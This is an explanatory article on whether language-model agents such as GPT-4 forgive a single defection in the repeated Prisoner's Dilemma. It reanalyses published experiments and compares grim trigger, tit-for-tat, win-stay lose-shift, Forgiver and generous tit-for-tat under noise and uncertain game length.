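# Do language model agents forgive a single betrayal in repeated games, and does framing restore cooperation?

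## What does it mean to punish a single betrayal for ever?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now work as agents that negotiate, buy and settle disputes for people. These dealings often involve repeated encounters, and sooner or later a partner lets the agent down. Researchers study how agents respond by using repeated games, in which two players face the same choice every round and can see what the other did before. The standard one is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds of it against a scripted opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round.

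To punish a single betrayal for ever is to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Whether it is a mistake depends on the game. Several different strategies look alike just after a betrayal, so it is hard to tell whether a model is following grim trigger.

### The game

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces puzzles with this structure to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed them at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gets off more lightly by confessing (defecting), whatever the other does, but both fare worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent (cooperate).

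Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. Two cooperators get the reward, R, each, and two defectors get the punishment, P, each. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

T > R > P > S.

With the common values 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore earns more in any single round, but if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Akata and colleagues used 10, 8, 5 and 0, which keep the same order. Most work on repeated play adds the condition 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation earns more than taking turns exploiting each other.

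Two letters record the outcome of each round, with the move of the player under study first. CD means that this player cooperated and the other defected. This player's payoff is S after CD, T after DC, R after CC and P after DD.

### Known and unknown endings

In a repeated game, a player who defects today may lose the other player's cooperation tomorrow. How strongly this discourages defection depends on what the players know about when the game ends. Suppose both know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no later cooperation to lose, so each does best to defect. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round nine will change round ten, and they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

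The argument makes the strong assumption that each player is sure the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a slight chance that the other player will not defect in every round can make frequent cooperation rational. In practice, people play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

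In an open-ended game, each round is followed by another with a fixed continuation probability. If that probability is 0.99, the game lasts a hundred rounds on average, but the players never know whether the current round is the last, so they can't use backward induction from a final round. Future cooperation is worth more relative to the immediate gain from defecting as the continuation probability approaches one, while a probability of zero makes the game one-shot.

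Knowing which round is the last seems to affect language models' cooperation less than theory predicts. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B play one another for ten rounds. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, four of the five still cooperated to the end, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. Because no model defected before the last round, these games don't show how models respond to a betrayal.

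### How a language model plays

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. Experimenters make it a player by describing the game in the prompt. Akata and colleagues wrote prompts that contained the payoff matrix in plain words, the record of the rounds so far and a question about the next move. The model answered with the label of an option. After each round, they added both players' moves and scores to the record and sent the longer prompt.

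Recent experiments still use this design. Affonso (2026) ran it on 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. His sample prompt, for round seven of ten, gives the payoffs and a history of four rounds of mutual cooperation followed by two in which the opponent defected. It ends with the question of what to choose now.

The prompts rarely contain the words "cooperate" and "defect". Akata and colleagues labelled the options F and J, and Pal and colleagues used L and R. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses blue and yellow and asks for a one-character reply. Models' training data includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the usual vocabulary might lead them to repeat textbook answers when the experimenter wants to see how they respond to the payoffs.

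The model keeps no memory outside the prompt. Playing a round doesn't change the model, and Pal and colleagues note that the interface researchers use to query OpenAI's models keeps no history of earlier exchanges. A betrayal in round one can therefore affect round six only if the experimenter includes it, or something that followed from it, in the round-six prompt.

Experimenters differ in how much of the game's history they show the model. Akata and colleagues supply all of it, as does Affonso. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses a rolling window of the ten latest rounds. A defection in round one would drop out of that window by round twelve, and if the model were still punishing it, the window would show only the model's own defections and the other player's cooperation. In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues show only the previous round,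 which fits a simple way of writing strategies down.

### Strategies as five probabilities

A memory-one strategy looks back exactly one round. In the notation of *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) it consists of five numbers,

(p0, pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD),

where p0 is the probability of cooperating in the first round and each of the others is the probability of cooperating after that outcome. So pCD is the chance that a player cooperates just after the other has exploited it, and pDC the chance that it cooperates just after it has defected against a cooperator.

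Always defect has a zero in every place. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and afterwards copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, and it won the first two. Its weakness is error: one accidental defection sets two tit-for-tat players taking turns at defecting. Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by letting a defection pass with some small probability q. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a formula, due to Molander, for how generous a player can be before stingier strategies begin to profit from it:

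q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this comes to one third. (The encyclopedia's own figure of 25 per cent does not follow from the formula.)

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and changes it if it earned P or S. Forgiver answers a defection with one defection and then tries cooperation again, even if the other player has defected a second time. Its name comes from *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013), a study of the game in which players take turns moving.

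Zagorsky and colleagues describe grim trigger as a machine with two states. It starts in the cooperative state, moves to the other as soon as the opponent defects, and never returns. This does not quite fit the format of a memory-one strategy, which has no such states and responds only to the previous round. Pal and colleagues write grim trigger in that format as (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which relies on the player's own last move to continue the punishment. If the player defected in the previous round, it defects again.

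The memory-one version behaves exactly like true grim trigger as long as every move comes out as intended. With execution noise, a chance that a move flips to its opposite, the two can behave differently. If a punishing player accidentally cooperates in a round when the other player also cooperates, the outcome is CC, and the memory-one version goes back to cooperating, while true grim trigger keeps punishing. One accidental defection of its own is also enough to keep the memory-one version defecting against an opponent who has done nothing wrong.

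The table lists the five probabilities and each strategy's first five moves against the one-time defector, the scripted opponent that plays D, C, C, C, C.

| Strategy | p0 | pCC | pCD | pDC | pDD | Moves in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | C D C C C |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q | C C C C C with probability q, otherwise C D C C C |
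| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C D D D D |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | C D C C C |
| Grim trigger, memory-one form | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | C D D D D |

Tit-for-tat shows how to read a row. It cooperates in round one while the opponent defects, so the outcome is CD. Its pCD is zero, so it defects in round two, when the opponent has gone back to cooperating, and the outcome is DC. Because tit-for-tat's pDC is one, it cooperates in round three, and the outcome is CC from then on. Grim trigger plays the first two rounds the same way, but it defects again in round three because its pDC is zero. The outcome is again DC, so it keeps defecting in every later round.

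### Starting retaliation and ending it

A player's response after CD determines whether it retaliates, and its response after DC, when it has defected and the opponent has cooperated, determines whether it ever stops. Tit-for-tat, Forgiver, win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger all have a pCD of zero, so they all defect in round two if the opponent defects in round one. If the opponent cooperates from then on, tit-for-tat and Forgiver cooperate again by round three, while win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger never do.

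A player that opens with cooperation never reaches DD against the one-time defector. Tit-for-tat and Forgiver differ only in pDD, as do win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger, so the two strategies in each pair play identically against this opponent. GPT-4's refusal to return to cooperation, by itself, fits win-stay, lose-shift as well as it fits grim trigger. An opponent that defected in the first two rounds and then always cooperated would distinguish them. Win-stay, lose-shift never returns to cooperation after a single defection, but here it would reach DD in round two and cooperate from round three onwards, while grim trigger would keep defecting.

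When pDC is between 0 and 1, it also determines how long retaliation lasts. Once a player has begun to defect against an opponent who now always cooperates, it has a chance pDC of stopping before each new round. The chance that it is still defecting n rounds after its first retaliation is (1 − pDC)^n, and retaliation lasts 1/pDC rounds on average if the game goes on long enough. That average is two rounds for a pDC of 0.5 and fifty for a pDC of 0.02. In a ten-round game, retaliation with a pDC of 0.02 would usually look permanent.

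Akin (2015), in *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, builds the same distinction into a definition. He calls a memory-one plan unforgiving exactly when pDC and pDD are both zero, because a player using such a plan who defects once will defect in every later round, whatever the other player does. The definition doesn't depend on pCD. One of his examples is Repeat, a plan in which a player always repeats their own last move. A player who starts by cooperating under Repeat never retaliates, but the plan still counts as unforgiving because a player who did defect would keep defecting.

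Real models differ on this point. Pal and colleagues asked each of their five models fifty times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four outcomes. After being exploited (CD), neither Claude Sonnet 4 nor GPT-4o cooperated in any of the fifty trials. After exploiting the other player (DC), Claude cooperated in all fifty and GPT-4o in none. These answers imply that Claude would punish the one-time defector for a single round and GPT-4o would do so for the rest of the game.

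That inference needs some care because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model's output nearly deterministic, so fifty identical answers are closer to one answer repeated than to answers from fifty independent players. A prompt that contains only the previous round also leaves out how DC came about. The model may have been retaliating, or it may have exploited a partner who had not defected, and a player could well treat those cases differently if it could see the whole history. Counting moves in games with a full history avoids this problem, but as Pal and colleagues observe, the resulting frequencies summarise what a model did and need not be the rule it was following.

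Published measures of forgiveness often cover only the start of retaliation. Affonso defines forgiveness as the probability of cooperating in the round after the opponent has defected. Against the one-time defector, the only such round is round two, and tit-for-tat, Forgiver, win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger all score zero in it. A low rate of cooperation after CD is therefore compatible with both one round of punishment and endless punishment. Over longer games against other opponents, the measure also includes rounds that follow DD, so Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift can both score fairly well, though of the two only Forgiver would return to cooperating with the one-time defector.

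## What did the original experiment with GPT-4 show?

Akata and colleagues wrote an opponent that defects in round one and cooperates in every later round, to test whether a model would cooperate again after a single defection. A game against this opponent shows whether a model retaliates and, if so, when it stops. GPT-4 did not cooperate again, and in this game it earned more by refusing. None of the other four models they tested behaved the same way.

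The experiment is old for this field. Akata and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in May 2023, with three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in May 2025 covers five models: GPT-4, the earlier OpenAI models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B.

### The design

Akata and colleagues first had the five models play 1,224 ten-round games from six families of two-player, two-option games. They scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 did best overall. In the Prisoner's Dilemma family it scored 0.871, ahead of text-davinci-003 at 0.841 and Claude 2 at 0.838. Because this measure counts only a player's own points, a model can do well on it by exploiting its partners. The researchers then examined one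 standard Prisoner's Dilemma in detail to see how GPT-4 was earning its score.

In that game T, R, P and S are 10, 8, 5 and 0, so a player who defects against a cooperator gets only 2 points more than by cooperating, while the cooperator gets 8 fewer.

The researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it would play ten rounds with the same player, but gave it no goal, such as earning as many points as possible. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0 so that GPT-4 gave its most probable answer. They also limited each answer to a single token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step, so GPT-4 could not reason in writing before it chose or give reasons for its choice.

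The researchers excluded smaller versions of Llama 2 and two other open models, MPT and Falcon, from the main experiment because these models chose whichever option the prompt listed first more than 95 per cent of the time. A model with that habit can seem to always cooperate or always defect when it is not responding to the game.

The five models played one another, themselves and three scripted opponents. One script always defected, one always cooperated, and the third was the one-time defector. All three scripts played the same moves regardless of what the model did.

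### How each model played

Akata and colleagues published the results as two heat maps in which each cell stands for one pairing. One heat map shows the percentage of rounds in which the row player defected, and the other shows the points it earned. The table below gives the defection rates for the five models and each model's average score across its eight opponents, calculated from the second heat map.

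| Model | Always defect | Always cooperate | One-time defector | Llama 2 | Claude 2 | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 73 |
| Text-davinci-003 | 40 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 63 |
| Claude 2 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 79 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
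| Text-davinci-002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 |

Every percentage is a multiple of ten, as expected if each cell records a single ten-round game. If so, the number of times each outcome occurred can be calculated from the points. For example, GPT-4 defected in 90 per cent of rounds against the one-time defector and earned 90 points. It must have cooperated in round one and scored nothing, then earned 10 points in each of the other nine rounds.

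GPT-4 defected only in games with a partner that had also defected. It never defected against the constant cooperator, itself, Llama 2 or text-davinci-002, none of which ever defected. Its game with text-davinci-003 contains a second case of lasting retaliation, this time against another model. After text-davinci-003 betrayed it once, GPT-4 defected in eight rounds. GPT-4's score of 83 is possible only if text-davinci-003 cooperated in seven of those eight rounds and defected in one of the two in which GPT-4 cooperated.

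The game against the constant defector helps distinguish grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift, which play identically against the one-time defector. Against the constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates again after every round of mutual defection, so it defects in half the rounds. GPT-4 defected in nine out of ten rounds, as grim trigger would.

Grim trigger does not fit all of GPT-4's games. Against Claude 2, GPT-4 defected in seven rounds and scored 43, which is possible only with one round of mutual cooperation, two in which GPT-4 alone cooperated, and seven of mutual defection. A player following grim trigger never cooperates again after being betrayed, so it can be the lone cooperator only once. GPT-4 must therefore have cooperated at least once more after Claude 2 first defected. The researchers also ran the pairing with the players' places swapped, and Claude 2's score of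 68 in that game implies three rounds in which it defected while GPT-4 cooperated. The game is symmetric, so swapping places should have made no difference. The different result suggests that GPT-4's play was not perfectly repeatable even at temperature 0. Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 shifts permanently to defection after a single negative interaction, which is accurate for its play against the one-time defector but not against Claude 2.

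Unlike GPT-4, Claude 2 defected in 80 or 90 per cent of rounds whoever it faced, including partners that had never defected. Its 80 per cent defection rate against the partner that defected once is therefore weak evidence about forgiveness, since it defected slightly more often against the partner that always cooperated.

Text-davinci-003 is the odd case because it was far harsher to a loyal partner than to one that had betrayed it. It answered the one-time defector with a single defection and finished on 74 points, the same as tit-for-tat, but it defected in 90 per cent of rounds against the constant cooperator. No deterministic memory-one strategy produces both results. Against the constant cooperator, it switched to defection after one round of mutual cooperation, while against the one-time defector it kept cooperating after nearly all of the eight rounds of mutual cooperation.

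Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected, even against the opponent that defected in every round and left them with zero points. This probably should not be counted as forgiveness, because their moves did not depend on the other player's, and a model that simply favoured one answer would have produced the same results.

GPT-4 was thus the only one of the five to cooperate fully with loyal partners but refuse to resume cooperating with the one-time defector. It averaged 73 points in this game, behind Claude 2 with 79 and the script that always defected with 80. The article reports that GPT-4 generally played better than all the other agents, and its average does beat the combined average of the other seven players, which is 61. The article also attributes GPT-4's success to its mostly choosing to defect, but GPT-4 defected in 41 per cent of its rounds, compared with 88 per cent for Claude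 2.

### What forgiving would have cost

Suppose a model cooperates in round one against the one-time defector and then defects in k of the nine remaining rounds. It gets nothing in round one, 10 points for each later defection and 8 for each later round of cooperation. The opponent gets 10 in round one, 8 whenever the model cooperates and nothing when it defects. Over the whole game:

model's score = 72 + 2k

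opponent's score = 82 − 8k

The order of the defections doesn't matter, because the opponent cooperates regardless. The next table applies this to the main strategies and adds "always defect", which gets 5 points in round one because both players defect.

| Strategy | Defections after round one | Model's score | Opponent's score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 72 | 82 | 154 |
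| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Always defect | 9 | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The scores in the published heat map match these figures. GPT-4 earned 90 and its opponent earned 10. Text-davinci-003 and its opponent earned 74 each, while Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 earned 72. Claude 2 cooperated again for one round and earned 88.

One retaliation evens the score at 74 points each. After four, GPT-4 has regained all the points it lost to the betrayal and reaches 80, the total it would have earned if both players had cooperated from the start. GPT-4 defected five more times after that. Each of those defections gained it 2 points and left the other player with 8 fewer, and the pair finished with 48 fewer points combined than they would have under tit-for-tat.

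Endless retaliation earns the model 18 points more than always cooperating here, because the opponent defects only once and never retaliates. The result changes if the opponent defects in round one and then plays tit-for-tat. A model that always cooperated would still earn 72 points. A model playing grim trigger would get nothing in round one and 10 points in round two, and then both players would defect for eight rounds at 5 points each. Its total would be 50, which is 22 points less than always cooperating would earn.

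### Retaliation or exploitation

A model that punishes the one-time defector makes the same moves from round two onwards as a model that exploits it. The games with the constant cooperator help to distinguish the two, because an exploitative model should defect against a partner that always cooperates. Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 both did, earning 98 points each. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80, so its defections against the one-time defector were, at least at first, a response to being betrayed.

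It is harder to say why GPT-4 kept defecting. In the game against the one-time defector, its prompt from round three onward showed that it had defected, earned 10 points and gone unpunished, and every later round added another example. Its prompt in the game against the constant cooperator never contained such an example, because GPT-4 never defected there. A model that retaliated once and then kept defecting because it was profitable would have produced the same record as one that would not forgive.

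Akata and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 had failed to understand that its partner was willing to cooperate again. In this version, they told GPT-4 outright that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points, the highest possible score against this partner.

This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 kept defecting only because it had failed to notice that the other player was cooperating again. The behaviour also looks less like punishment, because GPT-4 defected here before the other player had done anything, whereas it cooperated in round one of the original version. Knowing that the other player would nearly always cooperate seems to have made GPT-4 less cooperative. However, the announcement also warned of a defection, and GPT-4 may have been reacting to that. A prompt promising that the other player would always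 cooperate would be a cleaner test of whether GPT-4 exploits a partner it knows to be harmless.

The researchers acknowledge that defecting can be the best choice for a player that knows how many rounds there will be, especially if it also knows that the other player will cooperate. They therefore looked for a condition in which GPT-4 would forgive, and it did so when told that the other player can make mistakes.

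### Changing the prompt

A model's choices can depend on wording that has nothing to do with the game, so Akata and colleagues repeated the match against the one-time defector with different prompts. They randomised the order of the options, replaced the letters F and J with X and Q or with R and H, and expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, which gave nine combinations of letters and currency.

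For each combination, they report the rate of joint cooperation, which is the share of rounds in which both players cooperated. Against this opponent the rate can't exceed 0.9, since the opponent defects in round one. Tit-for-tat would reach 0.8 and grim trigger would stay at zero. GPT-4's rate was 0.1 or lower in seven of the nine combinations, so both players cooperated in at most about one round. Both exceptions used coins.

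The researchers conclude that no particular feature of the prompt caused GPT-4's reluctance to forgive. The seven consistent results do show that neither the letters F and J nor the use of points was responsible. But two of the three prompts with coins gave a different result even though the payoffs were the same, and it is not obvious why coins should make GPT-4 more cooperative than dollars. With so little randomness in the model's answers, the nine combinations amount to roughly nine observations, and two exceptions out of nine are too many to ignore. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4 usually refused to forgive in this game, and that a small change of wording sometimes altered its response.

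GPT-4 still refused to forgive a betrayal when the researchers varied the game in other ways. They framed it as a cooking competition or a collaborative project, described the payoffs in words instead of numbers, added an explicit goal to the prompt and made the games longer.

The longer games are a weaker test than they may appear, because lengthening the game against the one-time defector also increases the reward for continued defection. In a game of n rounds against this opponent, grim trigger earns 10(n − 1) points and tit-for-tat earns 8(n − 1) + 2, so refusing to forgive earns an extra 2(n − 2) points, or 16 over ten rounds and 36 over twenty. A model would therefore be expected to keep defecting whether it was punishing the opponent or trying to score more points.

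### The last round and the chance of another

Akata and colleagues note that GPT-4's continual defection matches the equilibrium of a game with a known last round, in which both players defect throughout. But its play as a whole does not match that equilibrium, because an equilibrium player would have defected in round one. GPT-4 opened with cooperation against every opponent and kept cooperating to the end with the four that never defected against it. In those games, even a player that did not reason backward from the last round could have earned 2 extra points by defecting in round ten, when the other player could no longer respond.

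The researchers found that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or in response to different probabilities that the game would continue. People often cooperate more when further rounds are likely. If GPT-4 had refused to forgive because the game was finite, changing the chance of further play should have affected its choices. Its defection after a betrayal matched the equilibrium, but apparently not because it had worked out the equilibrium.

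Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may lack any mechanism for backward induction or long-term planning, perhaps because its training to predict the next token leads it to focus on the immediate context. They also say it tends to defect when the situation is uncertain. The experiment did not test the explanation about training, and the claim about uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the heat maps. GPT-4 cooperated with all eight opponents in round one, when a player is most uncertain about its partner because it has seen no moves.

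## Is refusing to forgive a mistake?

GPT-4 earned more points by refusing to forgive than it would have by forgiving, but only because the scripted opponent never retaliated. Against an opponent that did, the same policy would have lost it many points. Game theorists have found that permanent retaliation is a good threat between players who never defect by accident, but that it loses them points once they sometimes do.

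### When both players know the last round

The simplest defence of GPT-4's refusal to forgive is backward induction, which implies that a player should defect in every round, including those after a betrayal. But by the same reasoning, GPT-4 was wrong to cooperate in round one.

It also fits badly with how people play. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that in many experiments both players cooperate for at least some time and earn more than the theory predicts. A small doubt about the other player's strategy is enough to explain this. In their main model, one player thinks there is a slight chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat.

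If Row defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, both players then know that Row is self-interested, so backward induction applies and they defect to the end. Row gains one temptation payoff but loses all the cooperation that might have followed. When many rounds remain, a self-interested Row therefore does better by imitating tit-for-tat.

To show that Column should cooperate as well, Kreps and colleagues consider a plan that amounts to grim trigger, in which Column cooperates until Row defects and then always defects. Column earns the reward for mutual cooperation in every remaining round if Row plays tit-for-tat, and gets the sucker's payoff at most once if Row does not. In a long game, even a small chance of many cooperative rounds outweighs that single loss. The number of rounds in which either player defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and on how likely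 Column thinks Row is to play tit-for-tat, but not on the length of the game.

Kreps and colleagues say that the limit is loose, and for the payoffs 10, 8, 5 and 0 it guarantees nothing in a ten-round game. A cruder calculation is more useful. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability d and otherwise always defects. A player who always defects earns 55 points against tit-for-tat and 50 against the constant defector. A player who follows grim trigger but always defects in round ten earns 82 and 45. The second plan is better when 27d is greater than 5(1 − d), or when d is above about 16 per cent. GPT-4's opening cooperation was reasonable if it assigned at least that probability to its opponent playing tit-for-tat.

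None of this makes it rational to forgive. In the model, an unprovoked defection by Row ends cooperation for good, because it proves that Row does not play tit-for-tat. The one-time defector reveals this with its first move. Kreps and colleagues also describe a version in which each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. In one equilibrium of that version, both players cooperate until the last few rounds. If either defects earlier, the other takes it as proof of selfishness, and the rational response is never to cooperate again.

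In this model, whether a betrayal is forgivable depends on what it reveals about the betrayer. Column's defections, unlike Row's, reveal nothing about Row, so with many rounds left Row answers with one defection, as tit-for-tat would, and cooperates again once Column does.

A selfish player would be expected to keep defecting, but the one-time defector cooperates in every round after its first defection. After a few of those rounds, the belief that it is selfish, which justified punishing it, is no longer accurate.

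In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium.

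### Grim trigger as a threat

When nobody knows which round is the last, grim trigger can support cooperation without any doubt about the other player's character. Write δ for the continuation probability and suppose the other player uses grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting now earns T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

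δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, the threshold is 0.4. A game with that chance of continuing after each round lasts fewer than two rounds on average, so the threat works even when the game is likely to be short. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.5. This agrees with a result from Pal and colleagues, who told their models the probability that the game would stop after each round. Llama 3.3 70B responded as grim trigger would at every stopping probability they tried, up to 0.5, and its strategy was an equilibrium at all of them.

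If two players both use grim trigger and never err, neither loses anything by threatening permanent defection, because neither ever has to carry out the threat. The threat is also credible, because if one player did defect, each would expect the other to defect from then on, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect.

A harsher threat does not always deter more, however. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat have the same threshold for deterring a player who would defect for ever. Tit-for-tat must also deter a player who defects once and then accepts a round of punishment to make peace. That player gains T − R now and loses R − S in the next round, so defecting gains nothing if the continuation probability δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). For Akata and colleagues' payoffs this is 0.25, which is below the 0.4 that both strategies need anyway, so in an open-ended version of their game grim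 trigger would deter nothing that tit-for-tat did not. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat needs a continuation probability of two thirds and grim trigger only a half, so the harsher threat helps in shorter games.

Punishing too lightly can also fail to deter defection. A constant defector facing Forgiver collects T and P in turn. With T = 5 and P = 1, that averages 3, the same as the reward for mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, any chance of the game ending makes defection the better choice. This is why the Forgiver strategy that Pal and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4 is no longer an equilibrium when the stopping probability is above zero. With T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0, Forgiver deters constant defection, but only if the continuation probability is at least two thirds.

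### After the threat has failed

Deterrence is a reason to threaten permanent punishment, but a much weaker reason to keep punishing a player who has defected and then resumed cooperating. At that point, the right move depends on what that player will do next.

Suppose the opponent defects in the first of ten rounds, then either cooperates unconditionally or plays tit-for-tat. Grim trigger earns 18 points more than cooperating throughout if the opponent cooperates unconditionally, and 22 points less if it plays tit-for-tat. Grim trigger is therefore the better plan if the chance of tit-for-tat is below 45 per cent.

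A player who watches the opponent can do better than either. It can keep defecting until the opponent retaliates, then cooperate for good. Against the one-time defector, this strategy makes the same moves as grim trigger and earns the same 90 points. It earns 63 points against the opponent who switches to tit-for-tat, where grim trigger earns 50. GPT-4's play against the one-time defector was therefore close to ideal for earning points, but we can't tell from that match whether GPT-4 would have returned to cooperation if the opponent had retaliated.

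### When a defection can be an accident

Grim trigger's main weakness is execution noise. If each player's move has a 5 per cent chance of flipping, two players using grim trigger have a 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, chance of getting through ten rounds without an error. On average, they cooperate with each other in about six of the ten rounds. Even with a 1 per cent error rate, nearly one pair in five makes an error within ten rounds.

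The effect of an accidental defection depends on the players' strategy. The table below shows the moves of two players with the same strategy after one such defection, with the move of the player who slipped written first. The last column gives the average score per player over ten rounds, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, when 5 per cent of all moves flip. Without errors, every player would score 80.

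| Strategy of both players | Outcomes from the accident onwards | Average score with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, memory-one form | DC, DD, DD, DD, ... | 68 |
| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD, ... | 69 |
| Forgiver | DC, CD, DC, CD, ... | 70 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC, DD, CC, CC, ... | 75 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.6 | DC, then CC with probability 0.6, otherwise CD and another chance | 76 |

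After one player slips and defects, two grim-trigger players end up defecting for the rest of the game. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. The player who slipped goes back to cooperating just as the other retaliates, and then the roles reverse. Two forgivers fall into the same alternation.

Two players using win-stay, lose-shift recover from an accidental defection in two rounds. The victim got the sucker's payoff, so it switches to defection. The player who defected by accident got the temptation payoff, so it defects again. Both then get the low payoff for mutual defection, so both switch back to cooperation. Yet this strategy never forgives an opponent that defects only once, because the recovery depends on the offender defecting again. A player can therefore refuse to forgive that opponent and still recover well from accidents with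 a copy of itself.

Tit-for-tat scores only about 1 point more than grim trigger here, despite its far better reputation for handling conflict. Under these payoffs, a pair earns 10 points in total per round whether one player exploits the other or both defect, so alternating revenge is as bad for them as permanent mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the alternation would earn each player an average of 2.5 points per round, against 1 for mutual defection. Tit-for-tat's other advantage matters more in longer games, because a second error can restore cooperation, whereas grim trigger almost never recovers. But a second error is as likely to turn tit-for-tat's alternation into mutual defection. Forgivers escape the alternation whichever player errs, because they also cooperate after mutual defection.

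*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even arbitrarily low noise sharply reduces tit-for-tat's performance against itself, because a long game gives rare errors time to take effect. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a formula for the long-run payoff that depends only on the ratio of accidental defections to accidental cooperation. If the two are equally likely, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, they average 5.75 points per round instead of the 8 they would get for constant mutual cooperation, whether the error rate is 5 per cent or one in a million.

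Whether players take turns or move simultaneously also matters. In the turn-taking game that Zagorsky and colleagues studied, Forgiver recovers from an accident within three rounds, but win-stay, lose-shift does not recover without another error. The language model experiments described so far use simultaneous moves, so Forgiver's success does not carry over to them directly.

### How much forgiveness is safe

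Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity, and he showed that this need not invite exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability q, and two kinds of exploiter limit how large q can be.

One way to exploit generous tit-for-tat is to always defect. The defector earns T when generous tit-for-tat forgives, which happens with probability q, and P when it doesn't, so the defector's average payoff is qT + (1 − q)P. This is no better than the reward R for cooperating as long as q is at most (R − P)/(T − P).

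The other defects once and then cooperates. It gains T − R immediately, and with probability 1 − q it is punished for one round and loses R − S. The defection brings no net gain as long as (1 − q)(R − S) is at least T − R, that is, when q is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). The safe level is the smaller of the two ceilings, which is Molander's formula.

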